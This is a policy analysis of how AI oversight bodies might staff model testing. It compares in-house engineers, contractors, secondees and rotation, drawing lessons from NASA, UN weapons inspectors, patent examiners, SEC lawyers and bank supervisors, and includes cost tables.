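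Control of the repeat tests matters at least as much. In Kalkar and colleagues' design, the administrator holds the money for these tests and also selects the panel that reviews disputed findings. A captured administrator could assign a lenient evaluator and then choose a lenient panel to check its work. The licensing body's quality reviews offer some protection, but the administrator sits inside that body. It would be safer to give the money for repeat tests to a separate organisation that can choose what to retest.

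## Technical teams employed by the oversight body

A common fund can stop a company from choosing its evaluator, but the overseer still needs someone who can judge the evaluator's work. The overseer could instead hire engineers and run the tests itself, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. The institute tests the most powerful AI models before their release and describes itself as the world's largest team of its kind. DSIT, the government department that has housed it, reports that the institute has grown to more than 100 technical staff.

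Engineers employed by the oversight body don't need the company's approval to keep their salaries. Their own employer can still pressure them, as FAA managers did when they overruled the agency's specialists on Boeing's designs. It can also do so through the budget, without anyone giving an order, as investigators found at NASA in 2003.

### NASA's safety staff

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing the crew of seven. Insulating foam had hit the wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blames NASA's organisation as much as the foam. NASA's centres had their own safety offices, but the shuttle programme bought safety services from them, so the staff who checked the programme depended on it for their livelihoods. Congress's audit office had warned about this in 1990, and NASA had never fixed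 it.

One safety official at the Johnson Space Center advised the shuttle programme and also ran a pre-launch safety review for NASA headquarters, and was therefore reviewing their own work. The safety offices couldn't do detailed analysis, so in meetings they had to either approve the programme's engineering or argue with people who almost always had more information. During Columbia's last flight, managers decided that the foam strike was a maintenance problem before anyone had analysed it, and saw no need for images of the damage.

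The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Warwick quotes board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The authority would set technical standards, have the sole power to grant exceptions to them, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch.

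One of the board's models was the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. Launches under that system had a 2.9% probability of failure, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. The Air Force may also have bought better rockets, so the checks may not explain the whole difference. NASA responded to the accident partly by creating an Engineering and Safety Center to carry out independent tests and reviews.

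The board's reasoning also applies to an AI overseer inside a government that wants its AI industry to grow. While DSIT housed the institute, it also ran Britain's plan to expand the use of AI and set up a Sovereign AI Unit backed by up to £500 million. In 2026 a minister said that the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. The move takes the institute out of a department that promotes AI, though a prime minister may want AI investment just as much. A separate budget with a fixed term would protect the institute better than the move.

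### What an overseer gains from its own engineers

An overseer that employs its own engineers can decide what to ask. In the monitoring example, its staff could compare the company's list of agents with the scheduler's records as soon as they thought of it, whereas a contractor might first have to renegotiate the scope of the assignment.

The overseer also keeps what its staff learn. An engineer who works out how a company labels its computing jobs can use that knowledge in later checks or teach it to a colleague. The US Navy's reactor programme, another of the Columbia board's models, records the reasoning behind every technical requirement. Its director serves for at least eight years, and key headquarters staff regularly take posts in the field. An AI overseer could similarly rotate engineers between companies, so that people new to a system examine it with access to their predecessors'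 notes.

Engineers who visit several companies can also compare them. Britain's AI Security Institute has measured the gap in cyber capabilities between the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the most advanced models, according to its 2026 job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. A team can measure such a gap by giving every model the same hacking tasks, then checking how much earlier the best closed model reached the best open-weight model's score.

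The institute can run an open-weight model on its own computers without asking anyone. It needs access through the developer to test a closed model, and the developer's agreement to test one before release. An AI company would struggle to make the same comparison with unreleased models, because its rivals are unlikely to share theirs.

Scores also depend on how much computing power the testers give each model. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". If a company reports that its model failed every hacking task, an overseer that has never run such tests might not know to ask how much computing power the model had. An overseer's own engineers could ask, then repeat the test with ten times as much.

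In-house engineers can catch a contractor's or a company's mistakes in the same way, as the NCSC did when it had Huawei's database searched. The British minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the institute's tests have also identified a large number of vulnerabilities in AI models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### Britain, the EU and the United States

In August 2025, about 90 of the institute's roughly 250 employees were technical. The more recent figure is "more than 100", so the technical staff have grown slowly unless the actual number is much higher. The EU's equivalent is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act. Its staff figures come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from about September 2025, so the office may be larger now.

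| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | More than 100 in 2026 | 27 "technology specialists" recruited in 2024; current total unconfirmed |
| All staff | About 250 in August 2025 | More than 125 in 2025, with 35 more planned |
| Advertised pay | £65,000 to £145,000 | $55,000 to $120,000, with very little tax |
| Budget | £100 million at the start; £120 million more announced in October 2026 | €46.5 million |
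| Source of money | British government | EU |
| Power to demand access | None; it relies on agreements with developers | Yes, under the AI Act |
| Nationality | Almost any for many technical roles | EU citizens only |
| People from outside | Some join on secondment | Can appoint independent experts to evaluate models |

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate serious risks, or to check compliance when the company's documents don't settle it. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses. The EU has had trouble hiring people to use these powers. Britain has the engineers but no legal power to demand access, so it has to ask companies for it.

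The AI Office also has much more to do than the British institute. It has over 100 responsibilities, and Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued that its safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people. The institute enforces no AI law, so its engineers can spend their time on research and testing.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under voluntary partnerships with developers. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) reports that companies currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements.

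In June 2026 OpenAI proposed making CAISI's tests compulsory. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that CAISI still couldn't block a release, and that a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The law's effectiveness would then depend on CAISI's staffing. If CAISI had enough engineers for only two evaluations and four companies submitted models in the same month, two could reach the public without a full test.

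Anthropic has proposed letting the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail its tests. If companies also had to wait for the results, a shortage of engineers would delay their products, giving them a reason to want the testing agency properly staffed. Under OpenAI's version, a company in a hurry would benefit from the shortage.

### When should a public body do the testing?

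*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed answer. It compares nine kinds of oversight in high-risk industries, such as aircraft certification, medical software and cyber security at nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the work themselves when the risks were highly uncertain, outsiders could be badly harmed, a company's claims were expensive to check, and the information was very sensitive. Stein and colleagues call this combination "criticality".

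Their advice for AI has three steps. The first is to decide how critical a check is. If it is highly critical, a public body or an auditor that it appoints should do it. The second is to ask who has the people, skills and access, or could acquire them efficiently. Private auditors make more sense when there are many routine checks and the information isn't sensitive. The third is to choose the kind of auditor that fits.

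One proposal would directly involve public bodies in testing the most dangerous capabilities when the tests need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms could run standard question-and-answer tests, examine a company's management and do most security audits, all under public oversight. By this logic, an engineer employed by a public body should test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, while a private auditor could check whether the company held the risk meetings it had promised.

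This advice is based on what regulators do, because Stein and colleagues didn't measure how well any of the nine arrangements works. That limitation matters in aviation, which they count as an industry where public bodies are heavily involved at every stage. Boeing's case shows that a regulator can be formally responsible for a check while the company's employees do most of it.

By one estimate, a public body would need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI in a place as large as the US or the EU. The estimate is based on the number of staff in other industries, scaled to the size of the American generative AI industry, then about $25 billion.

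| Field | Public staff in the US | Scaled to the AI industry of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cyber security | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power grid cyber security | Fewer than 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Telecoms devices | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 |

The estimates range from under 30 people to 2,000, so "hundreds" is largely a judgement. Stein and colleagues call the figures rough and acknowledge that the size of the industry may not match the demand for audits. If AI revenue doubled, this method would double the estimated staff even if the same companies released the same number of models.

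Their estimate for a single test is easier to use. They assume collecting evidence on one threat could take up to a dozen auditors. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a national body that would spend up to 30 days testing each model for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. With a dozen people on each of the three kinds of capability, one model would occupy 36 testers, and five models at once would need 180.

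Governments and companies have since followed only part of this advice. The British institute tests unreleased models, and Illinois will leave audits of companies' safety rules to private firms, much as Stein and colleagues suggested. But Stein and colleagues would let outside specialists do the most sensitive work only if a public body appointed them, and Anthropic chose METR itself.

There is still no agreement on who should run the tests. Nguyen and colleagues favour public-interest organisations, such as the research institute RAND working with a civil liberties group. Khan argues that with only about five leading AI companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from nothing. Khan's argument is stronger for now, because about five companies are too few customers to support a market of competing assessors. It would weaken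 if many more companies could build advanced models.

### What 30 engineers would cost

The AI Security Institute's job advertisement also gives its full pay scale. Each salary combines a base with a technical allowance, and the employer pays 28.97% of the base into a pension. The calculation below assumes that engineers are on this scale, and uses the midpoint of each salary band and an invented mix of junior and senior staff.

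| Level | Engineers | Salary each | Base part of salary | Pension each | Total for the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | £70,000 | £39,850 | £11,545 | £326,000 |
| 4 | 8 | £90,000 | £47,355 | £13,719 | £830,000 |
| 5 | 10 | £110,000 | £61,620 | £17,851 | £1,279,000 |
| 6 | 6 | £130,000 | £74,605 | £21,613 | £910,000 |
| 7 | 2 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £21,613 | £333,000 |
| Total | 30 | | | | £3,677,000 |

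Salaries make up £3.17 million of that total and pensions £0.51 million. British employers also pay National Insurance, a payroll tax, at 15% of each salary above £5,000, which adds about £0.45 million and brings the payroll to roughly £4.1 million a year. If managers, offices, security and administration add another half, the team costs about £6.2 million a year.

The payroll for the 30 engineers would be about £2.6 million if they were all at the bottom of the pay scale and £5.6 million if they were all at the top. These figures exclude the computing power for tests, which could be a large extra cost given the institute's own warning about expensive evaluations.

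In October 2026 the British government promised the institute an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That would pay for this team for about 19 years, excluding computing costs. Money for salaries is therefore unlikely to limit a government this committed to testing AI.

AI companies pay far more. Transformer reports that technical staff at the top companies can easily earn packages worth $1 million or more. At $1 million each, 30 engineers would cost about £22 million a year, seven times the total salaries in the table. Doubling every salary would cost a government about £3.6 million more, including National Insurance, and the engineers would still earn less than a third of what these companies can offer at the top. But it might be enough for people who would like to do the work and can't afford the pay cut at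 current salaries.

### Taxes or a levy

Taxpayers fund the British institute. New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI that takes effect in January 2027, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Those developers will pay the office's costs through regular compulsory fees.

A levy doesn't give a company the hold over its checkers that a client has over a contractor, because the company has to pay regardless of what the engineers report. If five companies shared the cost of the 30-engineer team equally, each would pay about £1.2 million. If one stopped developing advanced models, the other four would each have to pay 25% more. Because so few companies pay, they can also easily agree to lobby for a smaller team.

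Researchers disagree about how much industry money is safe. Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees. Nguyen and colleagues want no industry money to fund the standards that define a safe model, though companies could pay for shared testing tools. They also want companies to commit to several years of funding and access in the same agreement, so that neither can lapse unnoticed. Even with a generous levy, an overseer's engineers would have little to examine if they had no right to test unreleased models.

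### How government teams fall short

The AI Office struggled to fill its most important technical jobs. A little over 100 days into the office's existence, Petropoulos and Reddel complained in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that it had no head of AI safety and no lead scientific adviser. Transformer found both posts still empty in 2025, months after applications for the adviser's job had closed.

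Pay was one reason the office struggled to hire, and the EU's hiring rules made it harder. Recruitment took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The office can hire only EU citizens and faces informal pressure to balance all 27 nationalities. Many of the Europeans with the right skills had already moved to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris. The office hired some strong researchers, including one from the British institute, but at least two of its staff left for that institute in 2025.

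Britain avoided some of these problems by design. The institute can consider applicants of almost any nationality, although the advertised job requires a security clearance for which people should normally have lived in Britain for five years. Its technical allowance, which makes up almost half of the top salary, lets it pay more than civil service scales allow. But a later government could freeze or withdraw an allowance more easily than basic pay, and the allowance earns no pension contributions.

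Even a fully staffed team can fall behind. Nguyen and colleagues note that models outgrow standard tests, so a test that separated safe models from dangerous ones two years ago may no longer do so. The institute gives its staff money and five days a year for training, and freedom to do their own research. That research is useful to a regulator because people who build new tests are more likely to notice when the old ones stop working.

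Public funding for these engineers depends on politics. The extra £120 million followed a series of AI security incidents in 2026. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the same Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate out-of-control AI agents. If a few years pass with few incidents, ministers may find this spending harder to defend, even if the engineers' work is one reason there were so few. NASA cut its safety workforce during years of successful shuttle flights, and the Columbia board thought that past success had made managers overconfident.

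Hiring engineers does not solve the problem of access. In Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister says developers respect the institute and "That is why it has early access". Companies could therefore withdraw that access if they came to see the institute as a nuisance. Its engineers would keep their salaries but lose much of the work they joined to do. Civil servants could then feel the same pressure that METR and Redwood Research felt when they wrote their report on OpenAI.

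A company could also limit access without refusing outright, by sending the model a week late or by providing a version without the tools that make it most capable. The institute's engineers would probably notice and could say so. Under the AI Act, the EU could demand what the company withheld.

### A small core that directs contractors

An overseer that can't hire hundreds of engineers could keep a small permanent team and pay contractors to do the rest of the work. Stein and colleagues suggest something similar, a pool of accredited experts that a public body could call on when demand rises. The permanent staff would write the questions, choose the contractors, repeat some of their tests, keep the records and decide what to publish.

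In 1996 NASA handed much of the shuttle's day-to-day operation to a single contractor. NASA had previously inspected the work directly, which it called oversight. Under the new contract it relied more on reviews and performance figures, which it called insight, and cut its compulsory inspection points by more than half. Experienced engineers changed jobs, and less experienced ones took over managing the contract. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had lost much of its own technical ability and come to depend on contractors to find problems as well as fix them.

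Late in 1996 NASA's safety advisory panel reported that the contract had not created unacceptable risks, but three years later another team warned that NASA's ability to manage risk was eroding. Engineers lose their skills gradually after a contractor takes over, so an overseer that outsources its testing may look just as competent for a while. To prevent this decline, the core team should carry out a few complete evaluations itself every year, including the tedious parts.

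The core could be as small as about 12 people. Suppose it needs expertise in five areas: computing infrastructure, model testing, cyber security, biology and statistics. Suppose also that each post is empty 10% of the time because someone has left and hiring is slow, and that vacancies are independent. With one expert in each area, the team would lack at least one kind of expertise 41% of the time. With two in each, that falls to about 5%. A technical director and someone to manage contracts bring the total to 12.

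A team of 12 would also have time to check the contractors' work. Suppose contractors carry out 20 evaluations a year, each taking six people six weeks, or 36 person-weeks. Repeating a fifth of them in full would take 144 person-weeks. Writing the instructions and reviewing the reports might take four person-weeks per evaluation, or 80 in all. At 44 working weeks a year, the two tasks together would occupy about five full-time engineers, leaving the other five experts for the team's own evaluations and for learning each company's systems.

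A core team of 12 would cost about £2.5 million a year at the larger team's cost per person. An overseer with £6.2 million would have £3.7 million left, or around $5 million. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts its second level of audit at $1 million or more, so the remaining money would pay for at most five, one for each leading company. The same money could employ 18 more engineers, who would be available all year and could investigate something unexpected without a new contract. Contractors make more sense for rare skills, such as handling dangerous viruses, and for surges of work.

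The minimum of 12 depends on the invented vacancy rate and the number of subjects. If hiring took as long as it did at the AI Office and a fifth of posts were empty, two experts in each area would leave a gap 18% of the time, and the overseer would need a third expert in the most important areas. A smaller team could still oversee a single subject, such as cyber security. But one or two engineers covering every subject would spend most of their time reading contractors' reports that they lacked the expertise to judge.

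## Secondment, job moves and long postings

Engineers on an overseer's own payroll may still not be fully loyal to it. Some may be on loan from an employer they expect to return to, and others may hope to work for a company they check. After several years in a company's offices, even an engineer with neither aim may start to see its problems as its managers do. Overseers have remedies for all three problems, but most mean losing some skill or make recruitment harder.

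### Inspectors on loan to the United Nations

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council set up a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Most of its staff were on secondment from national governments, which went on paying them. Even its deputy head, Charles Duelfer, was on loan from the US State Department, as he recalls in Yale-UN Oral History's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000). Borrowing people was probably the quickest way to start, because governments employed most of those who could recognise a hidden weapons programme.

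According to the Arms Control Association's *Shifting Priorities*, UN weapons inspections in Iraq stopped in December 1998 after American and British airstrikes. Early the next year, newspapers reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM, the UN inspection body, to spy on Iraq. A seconded inspector has two employers, so the Iraqis could not know which one a question was for. An AI company would have the same worry about an engineer on loan from a rival.

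The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, reports that a UN panel reviewed the system in 1999 and advised recruiting inspectors as international civil servants. The panel also wanted a "one-way only" relationship with intelligence agencies, which could pass tips to the inspectors but get nothing back.

That December, under Resolution 1284, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a commission called UNMOVIC. The United Nations (2000) plan for UNMOVIC made most of its staff UN employees, who could not seek or take instructions from any government. Outside specialists could join an inspection, but they had to complete UNMOVIC's training first and work under a UN contract. If someone else was paying an expert, UNMOVIC could use them only in special circumstances and with its chairman's approval.

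Governments also lost their say over whom the inspectorate hired. In 2002 a British minister told Parliament that seven Britons worked full-time for UNMOVIC "as far as we are aware", because it had no obligation to tell him (Hansard, 2002). Iraq's oil exports funded UNMOVIC, according to its *Basic facts*, so Iraq paid for its inspectors without choosing them, much as AI companies would under a levy.

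The new commission, UNMOVIC, started with much less experience. By April 2000 about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left. The change of employer was one cause, but many would probably have left anyway because inspectors had been out of Iraq for more than a year. Those who remained could apply for the new jobs but had no right to them. The Arms Control Association reports that negotiators had removed wording from the resolution that explicitly allowed UNMOVIC to hire them. Some feared that the new team would be worse at spotting contradictions in Iraq's declarations.

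UNMOVIC inspected Iraq from November 2002 to March 2003 and found no substantial evidence of an active unconventional weapons programme. The teams that searched after the invasion found none either, according to World Politics Review. So UNMOVIC seems to have been right when the American and British governments were claiming otherwise. This fits the idea that being employed by the UN protected its inspectors' judgement, but it is only one case, and UNSCOM's secondees might have reached the same conclusion.

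Ewen Buchanan, who worked for both commissions, told The Herald that successive chairmen had kept them impartial. He had a stake in their reputation, but his view suggests that good leadership can make up for some of the weaknesses of secondment. He also regretted that most of the expertise was lost when UNMOVIC closed. An overseer that stops using secondees could keep some of their expertise by offering the best of them permanent jobs and paying for a few months of overlap with their replacements.

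### Engineers on loan from technology companies

In December 2025 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, launched the US Tech Force to recruit early-career engineers for limited terms. About 30 companies agreed to supply managers for it, according to Nextgov's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026). beSpacific's *DOJ clears way for government to hire technologists* lists OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia among them. OPM created the Tech Force to modernise government technology, not to check AI companies, but an overseer that borrowed engineers from them might adopt similar rules.

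The main legal question was whether secondees could keep receiving company shares while working for the government. Technology companies often promise employees shares that arrive in instalments for as long as they stay. Nextgov's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) explains that people who leave normally forfeit the remaining instalments. American law bars federal employees from taking outside pay for their government work. In March 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) that secondees can generally keep receiving shares their company awarded before the posting. It reasoned that the shares reward earlier work and that employees who took leave for another reason would also receive them.

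The table combines this opinion with comments that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, made to reporters, as covered in Nextgov's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025) and Fortune (2026).

| Question | Rule for a company secondee |
|---|---|
| Employment | A full-time government job, on unpaid leave from the company |
| Length | One to two years |
| Shares already owned | No duty to sell |
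| Shares awarded earlier but still to arrive | Continue on the usual schedule |
| New share awards during the posting | Could break the law |
| Decisions that affect the company | The secondee has to stay out of them |
| Government purchasing | OPM has promised to keep secondees out of such decisions |
| Return | The secondee can go back to the old job |

The opinion assumes a large, publicly traded company and a fairly junior employee on a standard pay package. It doesn't cover start-ups or senior executives, whose share awards can be more complicated. OpenAI wasn't publicly traded when the department issued the opinion, so its secondees may need separate advice.

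Suppose a company promised an engineer $600,000 of shares in December 2024, in quarterly instalments over three years. By January 2026, she is still owed $400,000, and she will receive half of that during a year in government. If one of her findings cut the share price by 10%, she would lose $40,000, not counting any shares she already owns.

The rule that keeps a secondee out of her own company's affairs would prevent the most obvious conflict of interest. It would work less well at an AI overseer, because there are only about five leading companies and bad news for one can help the others. A version strict enough to cover competitors might exclude her from most of the overseer's checks. She could still build testing tools or teach colleagues how AI companies organise their records, which may be the best use of her time anyway.

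The overseer could instead make her sell her shares and resign from the company. Selling costs her little, since she can invest the money elsewhere. But resigning would cost her the $400,000, more than two and a half years' salary for a mid-level engineer at Britain's AI Security Institute, and few people would accept that. The company could deliver her remaining shares early so that she could sell them before starting. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department once approved a deal like this because the company had done the same for former employees who needed it for other reasons.

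A secondee who expects to return to her company has a reason to avoid annoying her future managers, even if she owns no shares in it. Kupor thinks the government can handle the ethics issues, and he does need to recruit, since around 322,000 people left federal jobs between January and November 2025. LawAI's *US Tech Force* also describes major benefits in the programme but warns that slow security clearances could cancel out its fast hiring. An overseer may do better to hire company engineers outright for several years, with no guaranteed job to return to.

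### Patent examiners and their future employers

Engineers who have left a company for good may want to join another one later. Many patent examiners in the United States make a similar move after a few years of deciding whether inventions deserve patents. They join the law firms that file applications for inventors, where they can earn much more.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. They found that examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to their future employers. The patent office allocates applications more or less at random within each technical specialism, so examiners couldn't have picked the easy ones from firms they liked.

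A firm might also hire an examiner because it had noticed her generous decisions, even if she hadn't been hoping for a job. But several results suggest that examiners were trying to please possible employers:

- They granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in the same ZIP code as the one that eventually hired them.
- Their leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring.
- They favoured firms near their old university, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference.

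The extra patents also seem to have been of lower quality. Later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often, and the extra patents probably covered more than a stricter examiner would have allowed. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this requires an explicit deal. Supervisors had to approve the decisions but usually did so with little scrutiny, partly because rejecting a junior examiner's work slowed the whole unit down.

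### Why SEC lawyers were tougher

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American investment law, also move to private law firms. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end, 31% had left for private law firms.

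SEC lawyers who left for firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been tougher while at the agency. Damages were 28% higher in the cases of lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for this kind of work than in those of lawyers who joined a typical firm. They were also somewhat more likely to refer a case for criminal prosecution or to charge the chief executive personally. The result held when the researchers adjusted for how likely each lawyer was to leave, which they did because more able lawyers might both win bigger cases and get better job offers.

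This is compatible with the patent result because the two studies make different comparisons. deHaan and colleagues compared lawyers with one another, while Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated different firms. Suppose most examiners grant 70% of applications, and an ambitious examiner grants 69% of those from the firm she wants to join and 60% of the rest. She is stricter than her colleagues, but she still grants her future employer's applications 15% more often than other firms'.

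SEC lawyers and patent examiners also have different incentives to be tough. Firms that defend clients against the SEC want lawyers who know how it builds a strong case, and an SEC lawyer can show she knows by building one. Her cases are usually against someone other than her future employer, whereas a tough patent examiner may be rejecting applications from the firm she hopes will hire her.

Some of the SEC results point towards favouritism too. Outcomes were weaker on some measures for lawyers based in Washington and for those who joined firms with many former SEC staff, two situations where connections may matter more. The study also covers only cases the SEC filed, so it misses any that a lawyer quietly dropped before filing. The researchers looked for signs of this in high-profile cases, where lawyers probably had less freedom not to file, and found none.

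An engineer who checks AI companies for an overseer and wants a well-paid job at one of them has a reason to become very good at finding defects, which would raise the detection rate at every company she checks. But she may be gentler with the company she most wants to join. When an engineer leaves for a company, the overseer could repeat a sample of her last tests there. This would take much less work than back-checking everyone, because it would only cover engineers who moved.

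### Moves in AI so far

People already move between AI companies and the bodies that test their models. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute. Paul Christiano led a safety team at OpenAI and later became head of AI safety at the American institute that preceded CAISI. Elizabeth Kelly, that institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. METR's evaluators have included a former OpenAI employee and someone in talks about a job at Anthropic.

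Nobody has shown that any of these moves changed a finding. The SEC study found no systematic difference between lawyers who had previously worked for private firms and their colleagues, though the data on earlier careers covered fewer cases. That is mildly reassuring about people who come from industry, but future jobs look like the bigger risk.

### What a cooling-off period costs

The usual remedy for such job moves is a waiting period. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's head of enforcement, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not personally represent the firm's clients before the SEC for a year. But POGO, a group that monitors the US government, points out that he could still advise colleagues behind the scenes. A similar rule would do little at an AI overseer, because a company that hires an overseer's engineer mostly wants her knowledge. An effective rule would have to stop her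 from taking the job at all.

Suppose a fifth of the 30-engineer team in the previous section leaves for AI companies every year, and the overseer pays each of them to wait six months. Six engineers on half a year's pay would add a tenth to the payroll, or about £410,000 a year. If the wait were unpaid, an engineer with an offer of $1 million a year would lose $500,000, and someone who expected such an offer might never join the overseer. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that restrictions could deter talented people in this way, and add that the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder.

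The overseer could apply the waiting period only to moves to companies the engineer has personally checked. This would restrict her less at first, but on a small team she might check all the leading companies within a few years. She would also have almost as much reason to please a company that will still want her after a six-month wait. A rule that takes her off a company's checks as soon as she discusses a job there restricts her much less, though it can't stop her from hoping for an offer.

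### Inspectors who work on site

Some regulators station their own staff inside the organisations they check. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. The commission pays them, its regional offices supervise them, and its rules have long limited each posting to seven years. METR's team at Anthropic also observes from inside, but Anthropic decides whether the team can stay.

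Large American banks have resident examiners too. The New York branch of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, once had about 200 of them, according to Financial Advisor. Another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, planned to leave a few examiners in each bank and move the rest to regional teams, which could look for risks that several banks shared.

Joseph Otting, a former banker, dropped the plan in late 2017 after becoming head of the OCC. The agency cited the price of office space in Manhattan and the time examiners would spend travelling to the banks. American Banker reports that Otting thought regular rotation already offered some protection. Examiners who work elsewhere would also hear less from the bank's staff, and this informal access is one of the main reasons to embed anyone.

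In 2009 the president of the New York Fed, William Dudley, invited David Beim of Columbia University to study risks to the whole financial system, as Beim (2014) later told the US Senate. His review found that the Fed's supervisors deferred too much to the banks and that staff were afraid to disagree with their superiors. The review relied on interviews, so we can't tell from it how many problems went unreported. Rotation might reduce deference to a bank, but a newly arrived examiner may be even more reluctant to contradict her own manager.

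The New York Fed was also growing quickly. An internal Federal Reserve memo (2009) describes an 18.2% increase in its bank supervision staff. Many of the new staff knew the industry well, but according to the memo, they could take time to develop "a supervisory perspective". An AI overseer that recruits mainly from AI companies should expect the same delay.

### Rotation and pairing

*Large Bank Supervision* (2017), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, warned that the Fed hadn't finished its system for managing risks such as capture by the banks. GAO has recommended rotating people in key decision-making roles. In a 2024 report, it criticised the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank regulator, for not requiring the case managers for large banks to move on after a few years.

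The FDIC did rotate the examiners in charge of those banks, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. But case managers also play an important part. Examiners at two banks told GAO they were concerned about managers who changed conclusions without consulting them or were not open to other views. If an AI overseer rotates its engineers but keeps the same manager in charge of a company's file for ten years, that manager could still soften each new engineer's findings.

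Rotation wastes skill every time someone moves. Suppose an engineer needs six months to learn a company's systems and does half as much useful checking during that time. Each move then loses three months of work, which is 12.5% of a two-year posting but only 5% of a five-year one. If familiarity lowered AI engineers' findings by 4%, the figure for returning auditors in Short and colleagues' factory study, a two-year limit would lose more checking than it gained, and a five-year limit would lose about as much as it gained. Someone who works at a company every day probably grows closer to it than an auditor who visits occasionally, so the benefit of rotation may be larger than this estimate.

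Rotation has another advantage that this calculation leaves out. An engineer who knows that a colleague will soon take over her files has a reason to report awkward problems before the colleague finds them. Rotation may also deter fewer people at an AI overseer than at a nuclear regulator. Nuclear plants are usually far apart, so inspectors and their families have to move house. Several of the leading AI companies are in or near San Francisco, so an engineer could switch between them without moving house.

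Pairing engineers can reduce the loss of knowledge. If two engineers each serve four years at a company and start two years apart, one always knows the systems and the other has come to them more recently, with fresh eyes. A defect that both have noticed would stay hidden only if both kept quiet. A secondee could also work with a permanent staff member, who would learn from her and could question any conclusion that favoured her old employer.

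The newcomer may pick up her partner's assumptions along with the useful knowledge. She could write down her first impressions before reading her partner's notes.

The biggest drawback of pairing is the number of staff it requires. Keeping a pair at each of five leading companies would take ten members of the 12-person core team described earlier, leaving two to direct the contractors and repeat their tests.
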